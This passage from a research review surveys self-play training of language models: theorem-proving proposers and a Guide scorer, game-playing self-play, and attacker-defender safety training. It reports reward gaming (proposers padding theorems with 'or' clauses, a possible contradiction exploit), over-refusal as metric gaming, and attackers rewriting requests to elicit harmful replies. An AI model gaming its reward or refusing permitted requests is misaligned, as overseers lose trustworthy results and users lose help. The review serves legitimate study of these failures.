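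Lean is attractive for self-play because nobody needs to know the answers in advance. The proposer writes a conjecture, which is a statement not yet proved, and the solver tries to prove it. A proposer rewarded by solve rate gains nothing from a false statement, because no proof exists and the solve rate stays at zero.

### Valid, hard and useless

The proposer can still game its reward, because a statement can be true and hard to prove without teaching the solver anything. For example, the proposer could write "For every whole number n, either n² + n is even, or n² + 1 is a multiple of 3, or ..." An "or" statement is true if any of its parts is true, and here the first part always holds. If the proposer adds seven parts that never hold, a solver that picks a part at random and tries to prove it will succeed about one time in eight. Under a reward of 1 minus the solve rate, the statement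 earns 0.875, close to the maximum, even though proving it takes only one easy fact.

The Self-play Theorem Prover in *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) uses one model as both proposer and solver. The proposer reads a theorem that the solver has already proved, the proof, and one lemma (a smaller result) that the proof uses. It then writes a related conjecture, and the solver makes 32 attempts to prove it. The proposer trains on conjectures that the solver proved at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts. One filter removes the fifth of these conjectures with the shortest proofs relative to the length of the statement, since a long statement with a short proof is probably an easy result made to look hard. The system also gives more weight to conjectures that resemble theorems still unproved. Dong and Ma added this weighting because the proposer had drifted towards algebraic manipulation,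 even when it started from number theory.

The system proved 28.5% of the roughly 89,000 statements in its main training set, where the previous best was 13.2%. With 3,200 attempts per problem, it also solved 65.0% of miniF2F, a held-out test of high-school mathematics, compared with 53.3% for the model it started from. The conjectures seem to have contributed to this improvement. When Dong and Ma left them out of the final round of training, scores on two held-out tests fell by 2 to 3 points.

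### Adding a Guide

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), Bailey, Wen and colleagues, including Dong and Ma, ran self-play for much longer on a much smaller set of problems. They argue that earlier methods stop improving because the proposer eventually learns to game its reward. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), adds a third role, the Guide, which scores each of the proposer's theorems for relevance and clarity.

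All three roles start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They then have separate weights, and the Guide's stay fixed during self-play. Each round has five steps:

1. For each target theorem that the solver hasn't yet proved, the proposer writes one simpler theorem that should help with it.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
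3. The Guide compares each new theorem with its target and scores it.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for theorems it proved in at most half of its attempts.
5. The proposer trains on this reward:

proposer's reward = (1 − solve rate) × Guide score

The reward is zero if the solver never proves the theorem, or if the theorem's solve rate is among the top 30% in that round. The first factor is an ordinary solve-rate reward. The second comes from a short rubric:

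Guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance ranges from 0 to 5, and a copy of the target gets a 0. The complexity of the theorem's conclusion ranges from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has assumptions it doesn't need and 0 otherwise. The score can't go below zero, and it is zero if complexity is 3 or 4.

The table applies the formula to four invented theorems, assuming that none falls in the easiest 30%.

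| Theorem | Solve rate | Relevance | Complexity | Redundancy | Guide score | Reward without the Guide | Reward with the Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and directly useful | 4/8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| Loosely related and cluttered | 1/8 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.875 | 1.75 |
| Long list of "or" clauses | 1/8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.875 | 0 |
| Very useful but still too hard | 0/8 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

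The clear theorem earns less than both messy ones without the Guide, but it earns the most with it. SGS rescales the rewards to run from 0 to 1 before each update, which doesn't change their order. The Guide can't raise the last theorem's reward, because the reward multiplies the two factors and a theorem that nobody has proved might be false.

### How much SGS improved the solver

Bailey and colleagues used 3,323 target theorems, ranging from school to undergraduate level, which software had translated into Lean from ordinary mathematical language. They had removed problems that existing provers solved easily and problems that looked impossible. The second filter matters because translated datasets can contain many unprovable statements. When Dong and Ma checked 20 unproved statements from their own training set by hand, only 7 were provable. Most of the 20 translations were accurate, but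 some of the original problems were missing an assumption.

After about 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the targets than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover did with four attempts at each. The comparison is uneven, because by then the small model had made about 1,600 attempts at each target and had trained on its successes. Bailey and colleagues describe the large model's score only as a point of reference.

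A better comparison is with the same small model trained on the targets without a proposer. The researchers tried three ways of doing this and kept the best. They then fitted a curve to each method's results to estimate where it would level off:

share solved after C generations = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

A generation is one output from the model, usually an attempted proof. R₀ is the share solved at the start, A is the ceiling, M is the number of generations needed to get halfway there, and B controls how sharply the curve rises. The fitted ceiling for SGS was 67.1%, which the paper reports as 7% higher than the ceiling for the solver alone. SGS passed the solver-only ceiling within 80 rounds and overtook the Self-play Theorem Prover on the same targets after about a million generations.

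These scores count every target the solver has proved at least once, so they can only go up. But the solver's success rate within a single round also rose steadily, so the gains don't come only from accumulating lucky proofs.

The targets are a good held-out measure for the proposer, which can't change them and gets no reward when the solver proves one. They are a weaker measure for the solver, which trained on them, so some of its improvement could be specific to these 3,323 theorems. The paper reports no test on new ones. Dong and Ma's miniF2F results are better evidence that training on self-written theorems carries over to other problems.

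SGS proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that the solver trained alone never proved. Bailey and colleagues present this as a sign that self-play reaches problems that ordinary training can't. That may be true, but the figure overstates the difference because it counts only problems that the solver alone failed to prove. A second run of ordinary training would probably have solved some of them too. SGS also had about 8 million generations, compared with 4 million for the solver alone.

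### What each part contributed

The researchers removed or replaced parts of SGS in separate runs on the same targets.

| Version | Result on the targets |
|---|---|
| Full SGS | Fitted ceiling of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Fitted ceiling of 65.5%, and behind full SGS throughout |
| Proposer not trained | Worse than having no Guide, but better than the solver alone |
| No Guide, and no target shown to the proposer | No better than the solver alone |
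| Different training method for the solver | About the same ceiling as that method without a proposer |

The Guide added a fairly small 1.6 points to the estimated ceiling. The researchers advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, because the estimate varied by about that much when they refitted the curve to random halves of the data. The Guide probably helped, since full SGS was ahead throughout training, but the size of its benefit is uncertain.

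Showing the proposer a target seems to have mattered more. Without the Guide or the targets, the proposer still wrote plenty of theorems that were difficult for the solver, but they were useless for proving the targets. With the targets restored and still no Guide, self-play clearly beat training the solver alone. The instructions also changed, however, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the targets. The proposer was told to pick a random area of mathematics when it had no target, and to write something useful for proving the target when it had one.

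*GASP*, a method for programming problems, similarly points out that not every hard problem is informative. It therefore gives the proposer real questions to work towards, chosen because they are difficult for the solver.

Never rewarding the proposer prevents it from gaming a reward, but also limits how much the solver can learn. In the run with an untrained proposer, the theorems didn't degenerate, but the solver soon mastered the kinds the proposer wrote, so fewer of them were useful practice. In SGS, a proposer that gamed its reward was still better than one that didn't learn. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, also uses a fixed proposer.

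The last comparison involved CISPO, a training method that scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem. It made the solver nearly deterministic, so its eight attempts at a theorem tended to all succeed or all fail. Either result gives the proposer a reward of zero, so it had almost nothing to learn from. A solve-rate reward needs a solver whose attempts vary, so the problem was a lack of variety rather than an exploit. Bailey and colleagues suggest that CISPO could work with an added incentive to keep the solver's outputs varied.

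### What the proposer wrote without the Guide

Without the Guide, the proposer drifted towards long conclusions full of "or" clauses. The share of its theorems with an "or" in the conclusion rose to over 80%, compared with under 10% of the target theorems. Its conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the targets. With the Guide, both measures stayed close to the targets' levels.

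One target could be proved by splitting into cases by the order of some side lengths. Late in training, the proposer in full SGS wrote a related theorem that assumed such an order, which is a sensible first step. Given the same target, the proposer without the Guide wrote a convoluted chain of alternatives.

The paper doesn't analyse why "or" clauses earned such high rewards. One reason, suggested by the invented example at the start of this section, may be that adding clauses lets the proposer adjust a statement's difficulty without finding new mathematics.

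The problem would not have shown up in an obvious measure of training progress, the number of theorems that the solver could learn from. That number rose as the proposer's theorems got worse, and it was much higher without the Guide than with it, so removing the Guide would have looked like an improvement. The increase came late, after about 4 million generations, and Bailey and colleagues say they saw the degeneration only because they trained for longer than earlier projects.

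This result limits what the gate experiments with Python programs can show. Those experiments were the basis for arguing that strict control over which tasks enter training is what keeps self-play stable. Lean's control is about as strict as possible, since every theorem the solver trained on came with a checked proof. Training without the Guide did stay stable, which is consistent with that argument. But a perfect check on validity didn't keep the proposer's theorems useful, and the extra practice on them didn't help the solver prove more targets.

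### Could the proposer game the Guide?

The Guide is a language model whose score is part of the proposer's reward, so training pushes the proposer toward theorems that the Guide overrates. The Guide's weights are fixed, so it can't adapt.

Bailey and colleagues also designed the Guide to counter particular exploits. Before the main experiments, they did a long test run in which they read the proposer's theorems, looked for flaws and changed the Guide's instructions to penalise them. One rule gives a score of zero to highly complex conclusions, which are almost exactly what the proposer wrote when the Guide was absent. This resembles KataGo's training on known ring positions, which worked against the attacks people had already found but left it vulnerable to new ones.

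A proposer might get around the rubric by using contradictory assumptions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a theorem that assumes both x > 3 and x² < 4 can be proved whatever its conclusion. The proposer could attach a short conclusion that looks ideal for the target, then control the difficulty by how deeply it hides the contradiction. The rubric takes off a point for assumptions that the proof doesn't need, but the proof would need the contradictory ones. Bailey and colleagues don't report anything like this, and the Guide might detect an obvious contradiction. A subtle one would be harder for it to detect, since it is a copy of a fairly small model and needed extra training on 2,048 examples before it could reliably give its scores in the right format.

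The evidence from the run is encouraging but limited. The Guide's average score started high and stayed high, which would also happen if the proposer had found a way to exploit it. The low number of "or" clauses isn't independent evidence, because the rubric penalises them directly. The best evidence is that the solver kept proving new targets, which the proposer couldn't fake.

The high starting score may also explain why gaming the Guide wasn't a bigger problem. The proposer's original instructions already produced theorems that the Guide scored highly, so there was little to gain from raising that score further, and the increase in reward during training came mostly from the difficulty factor. Harder targets or a longer run could change this. Bailey and colleagues expect that a fixed Guide won't be enough for the most difficult problems, because which theorems are helpful will change as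 the solver improves. They suggest training the Guide to give high scores to theorems that were soon followed by a proof of their target.

The existing SGS data provide weak evidence that this could work. For the last 300 targets that SGS solved, the proposer's theorems became suitable for training more often as the solver got closer to a proof. This is consistent with the theorems helping, but a solver that is about to prove a target would probably also do better on easier theorems like it, whether or not they had contributed.

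*CompassPlay* scores a new theorem by how training on it would change the solver, rather than by a language model's judgment. In its theorem-proving experiments, which reuse the same 3,323 targets, the proposer starts from a target that the solver has already proved. The proposer earns a higher reward if training on its new theorem would change the solver in much the same way as training on the known proof. This should make it harder to earn a high reward with a theorem that only looks relevant, but the proposer could still earn one by nearly copying the original theorem. One version therefore also rewards novelty.

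### What makes a self-written theorem useful

Bailey and colleagues treat a theorem as useful if it helps with a particular target. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, look for a definition of usefulness that doesn't require a target.

They picture all possible theorems as points in an infinite network. Two theorems can be linked only if any model of the kind being trained would be about as likely to prove one as the other. The proposer starts from a theorem the solver can prove and follows a random link to a neighbour. The solver should have a reasonable chance of proving the neighbour too, so a few attempts will usually produce a proof it can train on. Repeating this spreads the solver's knowledge through the network.

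How fast it spreads depends on how well connected the network is. Suppose that for any finite group of theorems, at least a share h of the links from its members lead outside the group. Let ε be the share of its training theorems that the solver fails to learn. Chen and Li prove that the number of theorems the solver can prove is at least a constant times G^t after t rounds, where

G = ((1 − ε) / (1 − h²/2))²

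If h is one half and ε is 5%, G is about 1.18, so the guaranteed minimum grows by about 18% per round. Growth is guaranteed only if ε is less than h²/2, or 12.5% in this example.

But a solver can prove a huge number of theorems that are very similar, such as longer and longer pieces of arithmetic. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within a few links of anything the solver can prove. On this measure, six theorems from two distant areas score higher than six from one area, because more new theorems are within a few links of them.

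Real mathematics may well consist of dense clusters with few links between them, and a proposer that moves at random could then spend a long time inside one cluster. Chen and Li's improved proposer looks a few steps ahead from each neighbouring theorem and favours those that lead to different places. They analyse an idealised network of equal clusters, in which every theorem is linked to all the others in its cluster and to one theorem in each of several neighbouring clusters. With 100 theorems per cluster and four neighbouring clusters, a random move leaves the cluster about 4% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for the improved proposer.

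This helps explain the "or" statements. Each one is technically a new theorem, but proving it probably brings few other theorems within reach, so a large supply of them adds little to what the solver can do. Dong and Ma tried to prevent a similar narrowing by weighting towards unproved theorems. However, diversity doesn't guarantee relevance. A proposer that spread its theorems across all of mathematics would score well on Chen and Li's measure but might not help with any particular target, much like the SGS proposer that was told to pick areas at random.

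The framework is entirely theoretical and leaves out important features of real systems. It assumes the proposer can always find a theorem's neighbours, and it doesn't allow the proposer to combine two known theorems into a third. Chen and Li also acknowledge that their proposer doesn't adapt to the current solver. It follows a fixed rule and earns no reward, so it cannot learn to exploit one. A trained proposer rewarded for diversity might learn to write theorems that only look different from one another.

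## Language models trained on competitive games

In a game with fixed rules, neither player can fill training with valid but useless tasks, as a proposer that writes theorems can. Skill at a game like tic-tac-toe has little use in itself, so researchers who train language models on such games hope it will carry over to mathematics and science. This is the strongest claim anyone makes for adversarial training. The hide-and-seek agents carried little over to new tasks. Language models might do better because they reason in words, so a model that learns to weigh up a bet in writing could use the same steps on a mathematics problem.

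*SPAG* (Cheng et al., 2024) was an early attempt to train a language model on a competitive game. It used Adversarial Taboo, a zero-sum word game in which an attacker tries to make a defender say a secret word unwittingly, while the defender tries to guess it. The model trained on batches of recorded play from this one game. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu et al., 2025) used several games and updated the model continuously as it played.

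### How SPIRAL works

SPIRAL uses three small text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker and Simple Negotiation. Kuhn Poker has only three cards. Each player puts in a chip, receives a card and may bet one more chip. In Simple Negotiation, the players trade resources that they value differently.

One model plays both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move. At the end of the game, the winner gets +1 and the loser gets −1, or both get 0 for a draw. No reward depends on the reasoning itself.

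Many games favour one side, so SPIRAL keeps a separate running average, or baseline, for each role in each game:

new baseline = 0.95 · (old baseline) + 0.05 · (latest result)

advantage = result − baseline

Suppose a win scores +1, and the player who moves first averages +0.4 while the other averages −0.4. If each role has its own baseline, a win has an advantage of 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second, who had the harder task. If both roles shared one baseline, it would be zero and either win would have an advantage of 1, so the model would get credit for moving first.

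Without this adjustment, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150, even though the games and the reward were the same. The reward depends only on who wins, so it does not penalize the loss of reasoning that is supposed to carry over beyond the games.

Every model improved with separate baselines. The scores below are averages over eight tests, six in mathematics and the other two in science and general knowledge. For the imitation runs, Liu and colleagues trained each model to copy 25,000 winning games by Qwen3-32B, a larger model.

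| Starting model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation on average for all five models, though imitation did better for Llama on two of the mathematics tests. Training on Kuhn Poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4, about nine-tenths of the full gain. Either training on a three-card game builds a surprising amount of general reasoning ability, or the model already had most of that ability.

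### Does the opponent need to improve?

SPIRAL's best evidence that the opponent matters comes from runs in which Liu and colleagues trained models against opponents that never changed. Training collapsed when the opponent moved at random. Models trained against two fixed language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, improved at first and then levelled off, with smaller gains on the reasoning tests than self-play produced.

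The win rates are less convincing. The model trained against Gemini went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, which the researchers interpret as exploitation, but ordinary learning would also raise the win rate against a fixed opponent. They take it as a sign of continued learning that the self-play model kept winning about 51% of its games against its version from 16 steps earlier. A model that had stopped improving would also win about half of those games. The early losses to Gemini may also help explain why training against a fixed opponent worked less well, since a model that always loses has little to learn from.

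Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *MARSHAL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model that already writes out its reasoning, on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a shared score. A version trained on Kuhn Poker against a fixed expert scored almost as well at that game as the self-play version, but got zero on all five other games. A version trained on tic-tac-toe against a fixed expert became better at tic-tac-toe than its self-play counterpart but worse at Connect Four. Training against a changing opponent therefore seems to produce more flexible players, but this comparison covered only games.

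*Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (Zhang, Rong and colleagues, October 2025) examines how strong a training opponent should be. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model played six games against a random player, a copy of itself, or a search program at one of six strengths. The researchers scored each move by how often it led to a win, then trained the model to prefer higher-scoring moves. Playing against a copy worked best, and the model trained this way won 54.76% of its games against an April 2024 version of GPT-4.

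The researchers' explanation is that an equal opponent produces a varied and balanced mix of good and bad moves. When they duplicated moves from games against the weakest search program to match the number from self-play, the results got worse. They collected the games before training, so the copy was an equal opponent but didn't improve. The result therefore supports matching the opponent's strength more than it supports an arms race. The main comparison measured only win rates, so it doesn't show whether anything carried over to mathematics.

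### What might carry over

Liu and colleagues think the games teach general habits of reasoning. A Kuhn Poker player holding the lowest card, for example, can work out that folding loses one chip while calling a bet loses two. Going through cases one at a time also helps with an equation that might have solutions for only a few whole numbers.

GPT-4.1 checked 290 records of play and 46,792 mathematics solutions for three such habits. The table shows how often each appeared late in training.

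| Habit | In games | In mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Going through cases | 72% | 71% |
| Calculating expected value | 78% | 28% |
| Recognising patterns | 35% | 45% |

These habits became more common as the mathematics scores rose, as the explanation predicts. But something else might have made the model reason more carefully, which would have increased the same habits in both poker and mathematics. Going through cases is a standard mathematical method that the model could have learned before it played any poker. A comparison with a model trained on mathematics, or on rewards unrelated to play, would be more informative.

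Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *STRATAGEM* that winning doesn't reliably show which habits are general. A player can win by remembering that a king beats a queen, and the reward reinforces this as much as calculating expected value. Their method multiplies each game's advantage by GPT-4's score for how abstract the reasoning was. It raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems, from 50% to 60%. Human raters also found the game reasoning more abstract. However, the method directly rewards text that sounds abstract, so those ratings don't show that abstraction caused the gain in mathematics.

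The same paper includes a partial check on SPIRAL. Feng and colleagues ran SPIRAL's official code, and the trained model scored 45% on AMC 2023, below the untrained model's 50%. SPIRAL's paper reports a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. The 5-point drop is only two problems, so it isn't strong evidence against SPIRAL, but it does show that a single score on such a small test is unreliable.

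MARSHAL tests a different kind of transfer by putting its model into systems in which several copies work on a question together. The model's average over seven tests rose from 72.5 to 76.0 in a system where the copies debate and from 79.1 to 82.2 in one where they cooperate. In the paper's example, a model that had learned to play second in tic-tac-toe also recognised its role as the opposing debater. The paper also reports fewer failures in which a model ignored another's input or strayed from the task.

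### Gains without useful rewards

The most serious objection to these results comes from research on uninformative rewards. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that some models get better at mathematics even when the reward doesn't depend on whether their answers are right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) notes that rewarding only the format, or even wrong answers, also produced significant gains. PasoDoble's solver likewise improved when a coin toss decided its reward.

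A random reward should push any given answer up as often as down, but Shao and colleagues argue that clipping, a limit on how far one update can change the probability of an output, amplifies what the model already tends to do. For Qwen, that is reasoning in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly finds that random rewards combined with clipping mostly change how varied the model's outputs are.

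Another possibility is that Qwen had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them from memory, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a test it had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. But another study in the review found gains in models outside the Qwen family. It found that the effect of clipping was too small to explain these gains and attributed them to the strength of the starting model. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause of the gains as an open question.

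The training questions may not need to contain any mathematics either. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random text. The results differed sharply depending on whether the text came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. This suggests that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour even when the question contains nothing to learn, so the absence of mathematics from SPIRAL's games doesn't rule out a similar effect.

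SPIRAL's result is more than a repeat of the random-reward result. Its main models are general Qwen3 models rather than Qwen2.5-Math, and they also improved in science and on AIME 2025, a competition test where the random-reward gains largely vanished. But some of its other results suggest that training brought out existing ability. Before SPIRAL training, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged an 18.7% win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash across six games and did worse than random play at tic-tac-toe. SPIRAL training raised the average to 59.5%, but the ordinary instruction-trained version won 57.6% without SPIRAL training.

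The starting scores also differ between papers. Qwen3-4B-Base averages about 32 on SPIRAL's six mathematics tests before training. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trains models on game moves ranked by a search program. It reports a rise from 24.1 to 36.6 on what appear to be the same tests and model. A base model's score can depend heavily on the prompt and on how it formats its answer, so part of a large gain may only make up for a low starting score.

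MARSHAL has a similar problem. When its model worked alone, the average score rose from 60.7 to 62.8, mostly because of one multiple-choice mathematics test, where the score rose from 39.8 to 52.0. But the untrained model scored 80.7 on that test inside the debate system, so 39.8 probably didn't reflect its real ability. MARSHAL also explicitly trained the model to follow a format, with a reward that included a bonus of 0.05 for each properly formatted move and a penalty of 10 for an invalid one.

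### Controls that would settle it

The most direct control would keep SPIRAL's games and training method but decide the winner by coin toss. If the mathematics scores still rose, the result of the game couldn't be the cause. The main experiments in SPIRAL, MARSHAL and STRATAGEM don't include this control. SPIRAL's random opponent isn't equivalent, because good play still wins more often against it. Liu and colleagues argue that its unpredictable rewards didn't help, and that this already answers the objection that any reward would have worked equally well. The fixed language models are a better control, and the smaller gains from training against them count against that objection.

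They also lack a comparison with the same amount of reinforcement learning on ordinary problems. Without it, a gain over the untrained model can't show that training on games has a special benefit. *GlyphBench* (2026) shows that the comparison is feasible. It trains language models on games, and others on mathematics and on code, and gives them all the same reasoning puzzles.

*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the effects of imitation and self-play. Its models first learned to imitate Qwen3-32B's play, including its written reasoning, and then trained through self-play. The results are averages over 13 reasoning tests for models trained on SPIRAL's three games.

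| Starting model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 68.4 | 68.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 42.7 | 42.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 |

Imitation accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and Mistral gained nothing from either stage. When Qwen3-4B-Base instead imitated the larger model's reasoning on ordinary problems, with the same amount of text, it scored 60.8, almost the same as when it imitated games. The improvement depended on the written reasoning, since copying only the moves and their format lowered the score to 28.8.

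The choice of games made some difference. Li and colleagues had a language model write 26 new zero-sum games while keeping the code that assigns the reward fixed. Training Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate play on this larger collection raised its score to 62.5. Many of the new games involve arithmetic, and the extra gain over SPIRAL's games was mostly in mathematics. Self-play with an improved baseline then added 0.3 to 2.8 points, depending on the model.

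### How much the opponent adds

SPIRAL's largest gains, 8 to 10.5 points, were in base models. The two models that had already learned to follow instructions or reason at length gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. MARSHAL's model gained 2.1 points when working alone, and self-play added at most 2.8 points in *GameSmith*. The tests differ, and a model that already reasons well has less room to improve. Still, the pattern suggests that much of the gain in base models comes from learning to use abilities they already have.

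Even the smaller gains don't all depend on having an opponent. MARSHAL trained one version only on Hanabi, a cooperative game. It improved by 2.4 points in the cooperative system, as did the version trained only on Kuhn Poker. In the debate system it improved by 1.3 points, compared with 2.1 for Kuhn Poker and 2.6 for tic-tac-toe. Competition may therefore help a little with debate, but differences of about a point are too small to rely on when some of the tests have only a few dozen questions.

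Imitation, with no reinforcement learning and no opponent that adapted to the model, improved Qwen3-4B-Base by 5.7 points, compared with 10.5 for SPIRAL. The 4.8-point difference is a rough upper limit on what the opponent added, because reinforcement learning on other tasks might have produced some of it too. The opponent probably added no more than a few points, and may have done so mainly by providing games of the right difficulty.

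## Attackers and defenders in safety training

In safety training, the contest is itself the useful task, whereas a model trained on poker has to transfer its skill to something useful. An attacker rewrites requests to draw harmful replies from a language model, and a defender has to answer safely. Usually, testers first find requests that get past a model's safeguards, and engineers then retrain the model to resist them. Training both sides together should find weaknesses faster. But there are no fixed rules for deciding whether a reply is harmful, so another language model has to judge it.

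*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model as both attacker and defender, a method called Self-RedTeam. The attacker receives a plain request, harmful or harmless, and rewrites it to mislead the defender, which sees only the rewritten version. WildGuard-7B, a safety classifier, then labels whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the defender's reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.

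### Four terms in the reward

Under the first term, the defender gains a fixed amount if its reply is harmless and loses the same amount if the reply is harmful, while the attacker gets the opposite. This stops the defender from simply complying with every request.

The second term depends on refusals. The defender gains if it refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one, and loses if it does the reverse. The attacker's reward is again the opposite of the defender's. This term stops the defender from refusing everything, which would earn a perfect safety score but make the model useless. Researchers call that behavior over-refusal, a very simple form of metric gaming.

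The third reward term depends on format. Both agents write private reasoning before their public text, and they are rewarded if a program can separate the two. This stops an agent from skipping the reasoning or revealing its plan to its opponent. The program checks only the layout, so one perfunctory sentence of reasoning would probably pass.

The last term applies only to the attacker and rewards it when the rewritten request keeps the original's label, harmful or harmless. Without this term, the attacker could, for example, make every request harmful, and a defender that never received a harmless request could refuse everything without penalty.

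The label is a loose check on intent, because the attacker can still swap one harmful request for another that the defender handles badly. The attacker that Liu and colleagues trained against a fixed defender seems to have done this, since it kept returning to a few topics whatever request it started from. Two other systems also check the content. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) never lets an unfaithful rewrite beat a faithful one. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) multiplies part of the attacker's reward by a score for how faithful the rewrite is.

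### Why refusing everything can win

The Self-RedTeam paper doesn't give the sizes of the terms. If the harm and refusal terms are each worth 1, the defender's rewards are as follows.

| Request and reply | Harm term | Refusal term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmful request, refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless request, harmless answer | +1 | +1 | +2 |
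| Harmless request, refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Without the refusal term, only the harm column counts, and a refusal always earns +1. The next table gives the average reward for four policies when half the requests are harmful. It assumes that answering a harmful request always produces a harmful reply.

| Defender's policy | With the refusal term | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0 | 0 |
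| Refuse everything | 1 | 1 |
| Judge each request, with 10% mistakes | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Judge each request perfectly | 2 | 1 |

Without the refusal term, a defender that tries to tell harmful requests from harmless ones earns less reward than one that refuses everything, because it loses reward whenever it answers a harmful request and gains nothing extra for answering harmless ones. Adding the term lets it earn more than the defender that refuses everything, even if it makes some mistakes.

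More generally, let h be the size of the harm term, r the size of the refusal term, and q the probability that a request is harmful, as far as the defender can tell. Answering earns more on average than refusing only if

q < r / (h + 2r)

When both terms are 1, the defender should answer if q is below one third. This threshold falls to zero as r does, and at zero the defender should refuse whenever it has any doubt.

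The refusal term also requires harmless requests in the training data, so Liu and colleagues made half of their 26,000 training requests harmless. *CHASE* (2026) trains its defender only on harmful requests, because the starting model already answers harmless ones well and would learn little from them. *CHASE* relies on the parts of the model frozen during training to keep it helpful. That may work, but the reward does not discourage over-refusal.

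Under Self-RedTeam's reward, a vague or useless answer to a harmless request still earns +2 because it is neither harmful nor a refusal. Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring replies to harmless requests on relevance and detail.

Liu and colleagues also prove that at an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender replies safely to every possible request. If some request drew a harmful reply, the attacker could send only that request, and the defender would then do better by refusing everything, an option the proof depends on. So the theorem guarantees safety as the classifier judges it, but not usefulness, and it doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium.

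### Safety, refusals and general ability

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and a version of Llama with its safety training removed. In the main version of the method, the models also trained on examples of ordinary helpful replies. These results are for the largest model, and both trained versions used the same helpful examples.

| Test | Before training | Defender trained alone | Self-RedTeam |
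|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed, WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Attacks that succeed, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Attacks that succeed, HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Attacks that succeed, DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 95.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |
| Chat quality, AlpacaEval 2 | 36.9 | 35.5 | 38.1 |
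| Following precise instructions, IFEval | 80.4% | 74.6% | 74.3% |

Self-RedTeam made the model much safer and only slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. The WildJailbreak results are the least independent of the training data, because the training requests came from another part of the same dataset. On DAN, Self-RedTeam had no advantage over training the defender alone for four of the five models.

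Over-refusal was worse for the Llama model without safety training, which had more to learn. The success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on it fell from 99.1% to 24.0%, but the share of harmless requests it answered also fell, from 99.2% to 80.6%.

The paper's comparison of Self-RedTeam with another safety method, LLM-LAT, shows why researchers need to test both harmful and harmless requests. On Llama, LLM-LAT cut HarmBench attack success to 2.3%, compared with 13.8% for Self-RedTeam, but the LLM-LAT model answered only 0.4% of XSTest's harmless questions. It still answered 82.4% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, so two tests of over-refusal can give very different results.

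Scores on knowledge tests such as MMLU barely changed, but chat quality was more fragile. When Liu and colleagues left out the helpful examples, the 14-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score fell to 21.0. The private reasoning seems to have contributed more to this drop than the lack of a reward for answer quality, because a version with neither private reasoning nor helpful examples scored 37.7, and its instruction following hardly declined. *MAGIC* (2026) likewise found that enforcing a reasoning format on the defender reduced general ability, so it applies its format reward only to the attacker.

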